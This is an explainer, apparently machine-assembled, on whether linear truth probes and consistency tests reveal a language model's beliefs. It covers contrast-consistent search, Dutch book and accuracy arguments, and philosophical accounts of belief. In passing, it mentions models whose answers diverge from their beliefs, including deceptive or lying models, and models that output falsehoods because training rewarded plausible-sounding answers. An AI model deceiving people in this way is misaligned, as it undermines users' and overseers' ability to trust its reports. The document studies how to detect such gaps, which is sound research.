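# Consistency tests as evidence that a probe reads a language model's beliefs

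## Probes, directions and consistency tests

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Between input and output it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that they can use some of these numbers to predict facts about what the text describes, such as whether a sentence is true, where a city is, when an event happened or how large a number is. A probe is a small separate model that makes such a prediction from the internal numbers alone. Consistency tests compare a probe's predictions with one another. If the probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.05.

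Consistency tests interest people who want to know what a language model believes, which can differ from what it writes. A model may repeat a common misconception, or output a falsehood because its training rewarded answers that sounded right. A probe that read the model's beliefs would avoid this problem. Researchers disagree about whether any existing probe does this, and consistency is one of the main kinds of evidence they use.

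### From a sentence to a direction

The model splits "Paris is in France." into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that in each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation.

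Linear probes began with image-recognition networks, on which, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio first tried them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical one for truth. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the full stop after "France" alone has 32 activations of 4,096 numbers each. They take the full stop because information flows only forwards through the text, and no earlier token can have gathered the whole sentence. From its activation h they subtract μ, the average activation of the training sentences, and compute

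p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, so it defines a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. Multiplying h − μ by w projects the activation onto that direction, up to a scale factor. The function σ then maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For example, it maps 3 to 0.95 and −3 to 0.05. If these readings separate true sentences from false ones, w is a truth direction. Each layer has its own truth direction, and these directions can differ considerably.

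Researchers can fit the direction w with or without labels. In supervised fitting, they supply sentences with known truth values. Logistic regression adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, while mass-mean probing sets w to the average activation of the true sentences minus that of the false ones. For unsupervised fitting, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses consistency instead of labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, feeds the model contrast pairs, two texts that give opposite answers to the same question, and looks for a direction on which the two probabilities sum to 1.

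A probe only observes activations, so to find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers intervene by changing the activation along it and seeing what else changes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark prompt a model to determine whether "Paris is in France" is true. They shift the activation towards the false end of a candidate direction and check whether the model now gives less probability to "True" and more to "False". If that happens systematically, the model was probably using the direction to answer.

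Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that reads a concept best is also the one that changes a model's answers most. In three models from different families, they built a continuous series of directions running from the plain difference of means to one that corrects for how widely activations vary among true sentences and among false ones. They compared these directions at settings that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading was never the best for changing the model at the main layer they studied; changes worked best nearer the plain difference of means. The best directions for the two purposes differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The phrase "the truth direction" is therefore imprecise even for a single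 layer of one model, and the results of an intervention along one direction do not automatically support a consistency test on another.

### What an accurate probe may be reading

To fit and check a supervised probe, researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on such sentences, truth coincides with being easy to verify online, being accepted by scientists and being believed by most Westerners. "Paris is in France," for example, is true and has all three of these properties. A probe that read any of them could score just as well as one that read the model's belief. A rival feature is a property like these that would pass the same test as belief.

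Tests on negated sentences suggest that some probes track something simpler than truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell fitted probes that judged truth with high accuracy on data without negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on affirmative city sentences in the early layers of Llama. These probes sorted new affirmative sentences almost perfectly, but they marked nearly all true negated sentences as false and nearly all false ones as true. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would make the same errors, since "Paris is not in Australia" is true but pairs a city with the wrong country. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

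It is harder to rule out that a probe tracks plausibility, because true sentences also tend to be likely. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, as *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes it, contains non-factual text that ends in tokens to which the model gives either high or low probability. A direction that separates these texts is tracking likelihood, since they contain no factual claims. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports truth probes that generalise well to other datasets, but says they may still follow the likelihood of a text more than belief. Unsupervised methods can pick up more arbitrary features. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) got such methods to pick up a fictional character's opinion, or a random word at the end of the prompt.

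Researchers can test how much of a probe's accuracy could come from wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares published probes with classifiers fitted only to short sequences of characters and words in the text. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the text classifier did little better than chance, but on two sets of number comparisons its accuracy was 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score on those two sets is very little evidence that the probe detects more than wording. Transfer between datasets gave stronger evidence. A text classifier fitted on the number comparisons scored 0.49, which is chance, on statements about Spanish–English translation, while the published probes scored 0.97. The probes had clearly carried over something besides wording, but it need not have been the model's belief, because a probe that tracked whether most people would call a statement true could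 also transfer from numbers to translations.

### The constraints

Labelling more sentences cannot rule out that a probe tracks some other property that matches truth on every sentence researchers can label. Consistency tests provide a different kind of evidence, because they don't require researchers to know the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still sum to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) describes a consistency check as a relation among questions paired with a relation that must then hold among their answers. The paper checks probabilities that models state in words, but the same formulas apply to a probe's readings. In the table, p(A) is the probe's reading for sentence A, treated as a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1).

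| Constraint | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | If "Paris is in France" gets 0.95, "Paris is not in France" gets 0.05. |
| Conjunction bounds | max{p(A) + p(B) − 1, 0} ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min{p(A), p(B)} | With 0.95 for "Paris is in France" and 0.90 for "Proust was a French author", the two joined by "and" get between 0.85 and 0.90. |
| Disjunction bounds | max{p(A), p(B)} ≤ p(A or B) ≤ min{1, p(A) + p(B)} | The same two sentences joined by "or" get between 0.95 and 1. |
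| Entailment | If A entails B, then p(A) ≤ p(B) | "Paris is in northern France" gets no more than "Paris is in France". |
| Converse relations | p(x is left of y) = p(y is right of x) | "The dog is to the left of the cup" gets the same as "The cup is to the right of the dog". |
| Transitivity | If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C | If Paris ranks above Lyon in population, and Lyon above Dijon, then Paris ranks above Dijon. |
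| Metric structure | d(x, y) = d(y, x); d(x, y) = 0 only if x = y; d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) | The distance from Paris to Rome is at most the distance from Paris to Lyon plus that from Lyon to Rome. |
| Effect of a premise | p(H after Q) ≥ p(H) if Q entails H; ≤ p(H) if Q contradicts H; ≈ p(H) if Q is irrelevant | "Four children are playing in some water" should not lower the reading for "The children are wet". |

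The premise rules come from *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), which compares a probe's reading for a sentence on its own with its reading for the same sentence after a premise. Different constraints apply to different kinds of reading. Negation and the rules for "and" and "or" apply to credences, transitivity applies to rankings, and metric structure applies to distances, such as those between cities on a map that a probe decodes from activations.

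No real set of readings obeys the formulas exactly, so researchers need a measure of how badly it breaks them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses the plain gap for negation, |p(A) − (1 − p(not A))|. By that measure, readings of 0.5 and 0.6 for a sentence and its negation are exactly as bad as readings of 0.89 and 0.01, since both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1. Paleka and colleagues object that these errors are not equally serious. They treat the probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculate the profit that a clever bettor could guarantee. With a standard pricing rule, the guaranteed profit for negation is

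−2 log( √(p(A)(1 − p(not A))) + √((1 − p(A)) p(not A)) ).

This measure gives about 0.01 for the pair 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. It gives more weight to errors near certainty and expresses violations of different rules in the same unit. A probe's consistency score therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

### Fitting with a constraint and testing with one

Burns and colleagues used negation as a training constraint to find their direction, so their fitting procedure rewards a probe for satisfying it. If the finished probe gives opposite answers to "Yes" and "No", that mainly shows that the procedure worked. A held-out test checks a condition on sentences or relations that were not used in the fitting. Herrmann and Levinstein ran such a test when they tried negated sentences on probes that Azaria and Mitchell had fitted on affirmative sentences, and the probes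 failed.

The value of a held-out test depends on what the experimenter holds out. Testing on new contrast pairs shows whether a probe's negation consistency extends to new subject matter. Testing a probe trained only on negations with conjunctions is harder, because its consistency must extend to another logical operation. Paleka and colleagues' work on forecasts gives a reason not to assume that it will. They built a system that adjusted a model's stated probabilities to remove inconsistencies. The system improved on the checks it was optimised for, but not on other checks, and its forecasts became no more accurate.

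Some consistency conditions hold whatever the model represents, because the form of the probe guarantees them. Schouten and colleagues, for example, combine the raw reading p⁺ for an affirmed sentence with the raw reading p⁻ for its denial into one averaged reading, ½(1 + p⁺ − p⁻). Swapping the two sentences gives ½(1 + p⁻ − p⁺), and the two results add up to 1 for any raw readings, even random numbers. Likewise, if a probe gives each city a single number for its population, the ranking by those numbers must be transitive, and straight-line distances between points on a decoded map must satisfy the triangle inequality. Transitivity is a real test only when the probe judges each pair of cities separately, so that it could put Paris above Lyon, Lyon above Dijon and Dijon above Paris.

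### Present, represented, believed

Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" 0.95, does equally well on thousands of other sentences, and passes a held-out negation test. People describe results like this with claims of quite different strengths: that information about truth is present in the activations, that the model represents truth, or that the model believes Paris is in France.

An activation contains information about whether a sentence is true if knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the sentence's truth. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines this with mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y), where H measures how unpredictable a variable is on average. A probe's accuracy on new sentences is good evidence that the mutual information is above zero. That result can be easy to get, because the information may already have been in the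 input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, note that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some geography. They call a network's internal model of the world "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract it from the input. Garg's text-only classifiers are a similar check that can be run in practice.

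To represent a feature, a system must use the information it carries about that feature. Yetman offers four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: an internal state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the ink at the printing works, but a driver uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents only the streets. A probe can't show whether a model uses the information it reads, since later layers may ignore it, but changing the internal state and observing the model's behaviour can test this. Li and colleagues cite a network for predicting the text of product reviews in which a single unit tracked sentiment. Fixing that unit at one value made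 the network write negative reviews, and fixing it at another made it write positive ones. An intervention that has no effect is weaker evidence about whether the model uses the information, because another part of the network may hold the same information and play the same role.

A representation must meet further conditions to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like representation should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across logically related sentences, uniform across subjects (the same direction for cities as for plants), and used by the model to produce its output. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The use condition overlaps with Yetman's causal conditions, but none of Yetman's conditions requires coherence. Yetman allows that coherence may constrain belief but denies that it constrains representation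 in general. A direction that breaks the negation rule may therefore still represent something the model relies on, such as whether a city and a country go together, even though it is a poor candidate for the model's belief about where Paris is.

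## Why belief is thought to require coherence

Many philosophers set a stricter standard for belief than for representation. They argue that a state counts as a belief partly because of how it fits with other beliefs, so someone whose other beliefs fit too poorly with the claim that Paris is in France could not believe it. One argument for this view starts from how people work out what others believe, and another starts from degrees of belief and betting.

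### Interpreting a stranger

In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to work out, from behaviour alone, what the speaker of an unknown language means and believes. He called this task radical interpretation. A year later David Lewis set a similar problem about an imaginary man named Karl. Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about Karl, including what goes on inside his head, and asked how to get from those facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings (Chalmers, 2025, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). Researchers who study a language model are in nearly the same position as Lewis's interpreter, since they can inspect every activation.

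Whether a speaker agrees with a sentence depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If Karl agrees to a sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean "It is raining" and Karl may be right, or it may mean "It is dry" and Karl may be badly mistaken. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, which Lander University's philosophy notes divide into two parts. The interpreter looks for logical consistency in the speaker's thought, and takes the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter would.

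If an interpreter translates a word as "not" and then finds that the speaker agrees to the same sentences both with and without it, the speaker might believe many contradictions, but far more likely the word doesn't mean "not". Davidson generalized this point. In a passage that the philosopher Henry Jackman quotes, he denies that anyone's words or actions could ever justify attributing a plainly contradictory belief to them, so an interpretation that produces such a belief must be wrong.

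The same reasoning applies to a probe, which translates activations into degrees of belief. If it gives 0.9 to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", a bad translation is a more likely explanation than the model believing both. The probe may be detecting whether Paris and France are associated.

*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes how Davidson starts from the constraints on a successful interpreter and infers that attributions of belief must respect norms of coherence. This inference is the weak point of his argument, because an interpreter's need to assume coherence may only show how people find out about beliefs. Davidson thought that what a fully informed interpreter could attribute to someone is all there is to what they believe. But someone who thinks beliefs are inner states that exist whether or not anybody could interpret them can accept his method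 and reject his conclusion.

### Credences and sure losses

The argument from betting goes back to work by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti in 1937. On both accounts, if someone's credence in a statement is q, then q dollars is a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.

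Suppose Ada has credence 0.8 that it will rain in Paris tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker sells her one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, for $0.80 + $0.60 = $1.40. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses 40 cents either way. If her credences were 0.3 and 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for $0.70 and collect $1, and she would lose 30 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

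The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that anyone whose prices break the probability axioms is open to a Dutch book. In 1955 R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets at prices that obey the axioms guarantees a loss. De Finetti called credences safe from a Dutch book "coherent". The axioms require that every credence lies between 0 and 1, that a tautology gets 1, and that for incompatible statements A and B the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the two credences. Negation consistency follows, because "A or not A" is a tautology and its two parts are incompatible.

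Philosophers accept the theorem but dispute what it shows about belief. One objection is that Ada can refuse to bet. Another is that she might meet a bookmaker who takes the other side of each bet and guarantees her a profit, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a Czech book. Ramsey's own remarks suggest a better reading, on which the loss is only a symptom of choices that depend on how someone describes the options. Ada would pay $1.40 for the two tickets separately, though together they are worth exactly $1. Some cases are awkward even on this reading. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof may be less than certain of it, which seems perfectly reasonable but breaks the axioms if they require certainty in every logical truth. The encyclopedia concludes only that, given idealised assumptions about how credences feed into the evaluation of bets, incoherence is a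 defect in that evaluation.

Betting arguments also fit language models badly because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model can't collect its winnings. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) rely instead on James Joyce's 1998 accuracy argument. It uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distance between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. The comparison below shows Ada's credences and a coherent alternative.

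| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 | 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth in both cases. Joyce showed that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth however the world turns out. If the aim is to be close to the truth, an incoherent believer is doing worse than necessary, and can know this without knowing which case is actual.

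Both arguments start from someone who already has incoherent credences and show what is wrong with having them. Ada, for example, does believe fairly strongly that it will rain. The arguments therefore support coherence as a standard that beliefs should meet, but they give no reason to think that a state which fails the standard isn't a belief. That stronger claim requires Davidson's argument or something like it.

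### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on both traditions. They ask when it is useful to treat an internal representation as a belief, and each of their four criteria has its own rationale.

Herrmann and Levinstein require a probe's readings to be mostly right where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should help to explain why a model performs well. They considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on misleading text could reasonably believe falsehoods, but decided that reasonableness was too hard to test. However, an accuracy test can't check readings of what a model thinks about unsettled questions such as free will or Keynesian economics.

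**Coherence.** The readings should be consistent, and they should also be rich, meaning that they extend to logical combinations of sentences. A method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" must also work when "and" joins the two. Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons:

- Decision theory and the theory of interpretation both define credences over all logical combinations of statements, and generally require them to obey the probability axioms. Beliefs that are supposed to explain a model's success should come close to the best available account of rational belief.
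- A measuring method should give the same result when researchers measure the same thing in slightly different ways. Swapping the two halves of an "and" sentence shouldn't change the reading, and a high reading for a sentence should allow them to infer a low one for its negation.
- Coherence makes it possible to understand the model as viewing the world in roughly one way. If a probe gave a high reading for "Seven is larger than two" and a low one for the statement that two is at most seven, there would be no clear answer to what the model believed about the two numbers.

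The measurement reason concerns the probe as much as the model. A thermometer is faulty if its reading changes when someone tilts it, and an erratic probe may likewise be measuring coherent beliefs badly. The last reason assumes that the model has a single view of the world.

**Uniformity** requires that the same way of decoding work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. A model that stored truth along one line in activation space but swapped the true and false ends depending on the subject would fail this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it lets researchers apply a probe where nobody knows the answers. What counts as uniform can change with the tools available. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically more complex sentences work better in later layers. A theory that predicted the right layer for each kind of sentence could count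 as uniform even if no single direction worked for all of them.

If a representation is a belief, the model should use it to produce its output. Suppose a prompt describes someone who is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true should recommend the umbrella. If researchers shift that representation towards "false" and the model recommends the newspaper instead, the model was probably using the representation. Most cases are harder to predict, because what a model does with a belief depends on what else guides it. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would give quite different answers.

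All four criteria come in degrees because they measure how helpful it is to describe a representation as a belief. Even human beliefs don't satisfy them perfectly. So one violation doesn't disqualify a direction, but Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how much coherence is enough.

They say that coherence alone is too weak, because many properties besides belief satisfy it. One is truth in another possible world, such as a consistent novel that places Paris in Spain. In the novel, exactly one of "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is not in Spain" is true, and the rules for "and" and "or" hold as well. Richer logical tests rule out some alternatives. "Most people believe it" does well on negation but can fail on conjunction. If one person accepts both A and B, a second accepts only A and a third accepts only B, then a majority accepts A and a majority accepts B, but only one person in three accepts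 both. No purely logical test rules out truth in the novel, and Farquhar and colleagues proved a related result for contrast-consistent search. Testing accuracy can rule out truth in the novel, since the novel's claims are false, and testing whether the model uses a property can rule out one that it computes and then ignores.

### Believers who are not coherent

Human beings are the obvious counterexample to the claim that belief requires coherence. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda and asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which breaks the conjunction bound. Nobody concluded that these people had no beliefs about Linda. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) argues that strict definitions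 of belief exclude much of what people earnestly tell each other. It treats "some kind of logical consistency" as one of several properties that a believer has to some degree, along with sensitivity to new information.

On Davidson's view, people can hold occasional contradictory beliefs, but such errors make sense only against a background of beliefs that mostly fit together. O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, therefore describes an imaginary community with contradictions everywhere, because its members feel morally obliged to believe whatever anyone tells them. O'Brien argues that outsiders could still understand them, because they would know about the moral code. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, makes a similar argument using parts of a mind that are too irrational for the principle of charity. The best reply to O'Brien is that the explanation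 depends on a good deal of coherence. To see the community as gullible, an outsider has to attribute to its members stable beliefs about what others have said and what morality demands, and presumably about where to find food. Their contradictions can therefore be widespread but not universal. This reply defends a weaker coherence requirement, which gives no reason to expect any particular pair of beliefs to be consistent.

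Theories of fragmented belief explain how a sensible person can be inconsistent. Lewis recalled that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never put the three beliefs together, because different parts of his beliefs guided him on different occasions. Robert Stalnaker held that one person can have several separate belief states, each consistent, and so can believe A in one and B in another without concluding "A and B". Andy Egan argued that such divisions can be useful because people form many beliefs automatically from perception, and dividing them keeps an error in one part from spreading to all the others.

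A language model could be fragmented too, with one set of beliefs guiding its answers in a physics exam and another in a horoscope column. Chalmers suggests something close to this for questions on which a model's verdict depends on the prompt. The model may then make different judgments at different times and have no stable belief. He compares this with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person has no definite belief but perhaps has beliefs relative to a context.

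On the fragmentation view, beliefs need to cohere only within each fragment. A fair test of a fragmented model would therefore compare probe readings taken in the same context, and would give less weight to an inconsistency between two very different prompts. The theory could become impossible to refute, however, since anyone could explain away an inconsistency by assigning the two sentences to different fragments. To avoid this, researchers need independent evidence of where the boundaries between fragments lie, such as a change in the model's behaviour from one kind of prompt to another.

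Some theories of belief don't require an inner representation of truth. Decision theorists derive an agent's credences from its preferences, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett attributed beliefs even to thermostats. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to language models and defines coherent belief by a model's answers, not its activations. A model that answers yes to "Birds have wings" and to "A blackbird is a bird" should also answer yes to "Blackbirds have wings". On such a theory, if a probe fails a consistency test, the probe may be bad and the model's beliefs could still be coherent.

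Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't need inner representations. They look inside models for the practical reason that there was little behaviour to interpret, while the internals were completely accessible. The lack of behaviour was a more convincing reason in 2024 than it is now that models carry out long tasks as agents. The internals are still completely accessible, which matters most when a model's answers might not reflect what it believes.

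### Definition, norm or evidence

The claim that belief requires coherence can mean three different things, and a failed consistency test means something different under each.

If coherence is part of the definition of belief, then nothing incoherent is a belief. A direction whose readings regularly break the negation rule then can't be the model's belief, however accurate it is on affirmative sentences. Few philosophers would apply this requirement to every pair of sentences. Davidson applied his version to a whole system of beliefs and allowed for lapses. The PhilArchive abstract of his 1985 paper "Incoherence and Irrationality" describes an irrational person as someone who has departed from a standard.

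If the claim that belief requires coherence is a norm, it means that beliefs ought to be coherent. According to David Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" falls short of ideal rationality in much the same way as someone who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q". Both people still have beliefs. On this reading, a direction that fails a consistency test may still be the model's belief, and the test may have correctly measured the model's own irrationality.

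If coherence is treated as evidence of belief, the assumption is only that beliefs are more likely to be coherent than other things a probe might find. The value of a test then depends on how often those rivals would pass it. Suppose, for illustration, that a direction for belief would pass a negation test 90% of the time and a rival feature would pass 80% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds in favour of belief by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which barely changes them. A fail multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, which halves them. If the rival would pass only 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 9. A test can therefore provide strong evidence even if it rests on a weak theory of belief, provided the plausible rivals would usually fail it.

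The choice between these interpretations also affects how researchers should build a probe. Requiring coherence when fitting the probe makes sense if coherence is part of the definition of belief, but it may hide violations if coherence is a norm that models can break. For example, Schouten and colleagues' averaged reading would make a model with contradictory credences look perfectly consistent on negation.

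### Whether the norm applies to language models

Hofweber and colleagues defend the norm reading, but they don't think the norm applies to every language model. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they violate standards of rationality that apply to them. Those standards don't apply to a toaster, so it is arational.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. Imagining that you are head chef at a French restaurant isn't defective just because it is false, but believing it would be. In the first stage of training, developers train a model only to predict text, so its internal states are good or bad according to how well they help with prediction. Even an accurate internal model of the world doesn't count as belief, because a false one would be better by that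 standard if it predicted the text better. They conclude that models with only this training generally have no beliefs and are arational. That can change if developers then reward truthful answers, connect the model to the world through something like a camera, or choose the training text for its truth. Once truth is the standard, coherence is required too, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

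Herrmann and Levinstein are more willing to attribute beliefs to a model trained only on prediction, because they argue that the goal of a training process doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution favoured reproduction, and humans track the truth anyway, at least in some domains. Hofweber and colleagues could accept all this, since they deny only that truth is the standard for the model's states. But the comparison is still a problem for them, because if the goal of the process set the standard, the standard for human beliefs would be reproductive success, and by the same argument they wouldn't be beliefs either. The disagreement matters for probes because the same direction, with the same readings, could exist in a model before and after training for truthfulness. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, it might be a belief only after that training, and no consistency test would detect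 the difference.

They also propose a definition of credence that doesn't use a probe. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities it gives to all ways of agreeing, as(p), do the same for all ways of disagreeing, ds(p), and ignore everything else:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model gives 0.60 to agreeing and 0.20 to disagreeing, its credence is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Suppose that for the negated question it gives 0.30 to agreeing and 0.50 to disagreeing. Its credence in the negation is then 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, and the two credences sum to 1.125 rather than 1. Hofweber and colleagues accept such results. They say that negation consistency is not part of the definition of credence, so a violation means the model is less rational, not that the definition is wrong. The definition covers only what a model reveals in its answers, so it doesn't work for a model that lies.

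Even where the norm applies, it is hard to tell whether a violation is irrational. Developers train models on text full of contradictions, so a model may contradict itself because it has learned its data well. Separating the two explanations requires controlling how contradictory the training text is. Hofweber and several of his co-authors did this in related work by training a model from scratch on partly synthetic text. The model's probabilities appeared to follow how incoherent the text was. They take this largely as a sign that rational norms have some effect, but a model that only reproduced its data would show the same pattern.

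### From features to attitudes

Every constraint on belief relates whole statements to one another. Negation, for example, applies to "Paris is in France" but not to "France". Researchers therefore have to connect a probe's readings to particular statements before a consistency test can provide evidence about belief. Chalmers calls this project propositional interpretability and explains why it takes more than finding a feature. A proposition is what a sentence says, such as that Paris is in France. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it, or supposing it for the sake of argument.

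Much research on the internals of models identifies concepts. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in a Claude model that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When they amplified the feature, the model mentioned the bridge constantly. This is good evidence that the model has a concept of the bridge, but not that it believes anything about the bridge. The difference can be serious, because a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

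To identify the propositions a model represents, researchers have to find out how it combines concepts. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Peru, two names and two countries are active at once, and a list of active concepts doesn't show who lives where. Chalmers describes a method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that uses one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to detect which name the model has bound to which country. Together, the probes produce a proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy. With a truth probe, the researcher instead supplies a complete sentence and assumes that the reading concerns what the sentence says. That assumption is wrong if the model has misread the sentence or the probe is responding to a single word in it.

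A further problem is telling which attitude a probe has found. Chalmers notes that representing a war as having broken out is very different from having a war as a goal. Probes seem suited to attitudes like belief, because researchers fit them to what is true, but neither a good fit to the truth nor coherence settles which attitude a probe has found. Someone who supposes that it is raining, in order to work out whether a match would go ahead, will also suppose that the pitch is wet, and these suppositions can be as consistent as any set of beliefs. A direction that obeyed every logical rule could therefore be tracking what a model is supposing for the sake of a story, or what it represents its user as believing. Belief differs from supposition mainly in its effect on action. For example, people take an umbrella if they believe that it is raining, but not if they merely suppose it.

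## Training a probe on consistency alone

Even if consistency can't distinguish a belief from a supposition, it could still narrow the search if few features of a model are consistent. In 2022 Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies consistency conditions that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy, so a direction chosen for its consistency would probably be a truth direction. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), finds a consistent direction without labels. Later experiments showed that this direction often represents something other than truth, and that the consistency condition contributes surprisingly little to the method's results.

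### How contrast-consistent search works

The researcher records the activation of the last token in each text of a contrast pair, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No".

The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. The difference in wording is a problem because a direction that detected only the word "Yes" would give opposite readings to the two texts in every pair. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the activations by subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. The table shows the effect with invented numbers, for a direction along which the word "Yes" adds 10 to the reading, "No" subtracts 10, truth adds 2 and falsehood subtracts 2.

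| Text | Raw reading | Average for that answer | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? Yes (true) | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Is Paris in Spain? Yes (false) | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Is Paris in France? No (false) | −12 | −10 | −2 |
| Is Paris in Spain? No (true) | −8 | −10 | 2 |

The raw readings are positive for "Yes" and negative for "No". After subtraction they are positive for true texts and negative for false ones.

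A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is the reading for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the reading for the "No" text, the loss for the pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two readings sum to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when at least one reading is close to 0. Training starts from a random direction and adjusts it to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

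| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |

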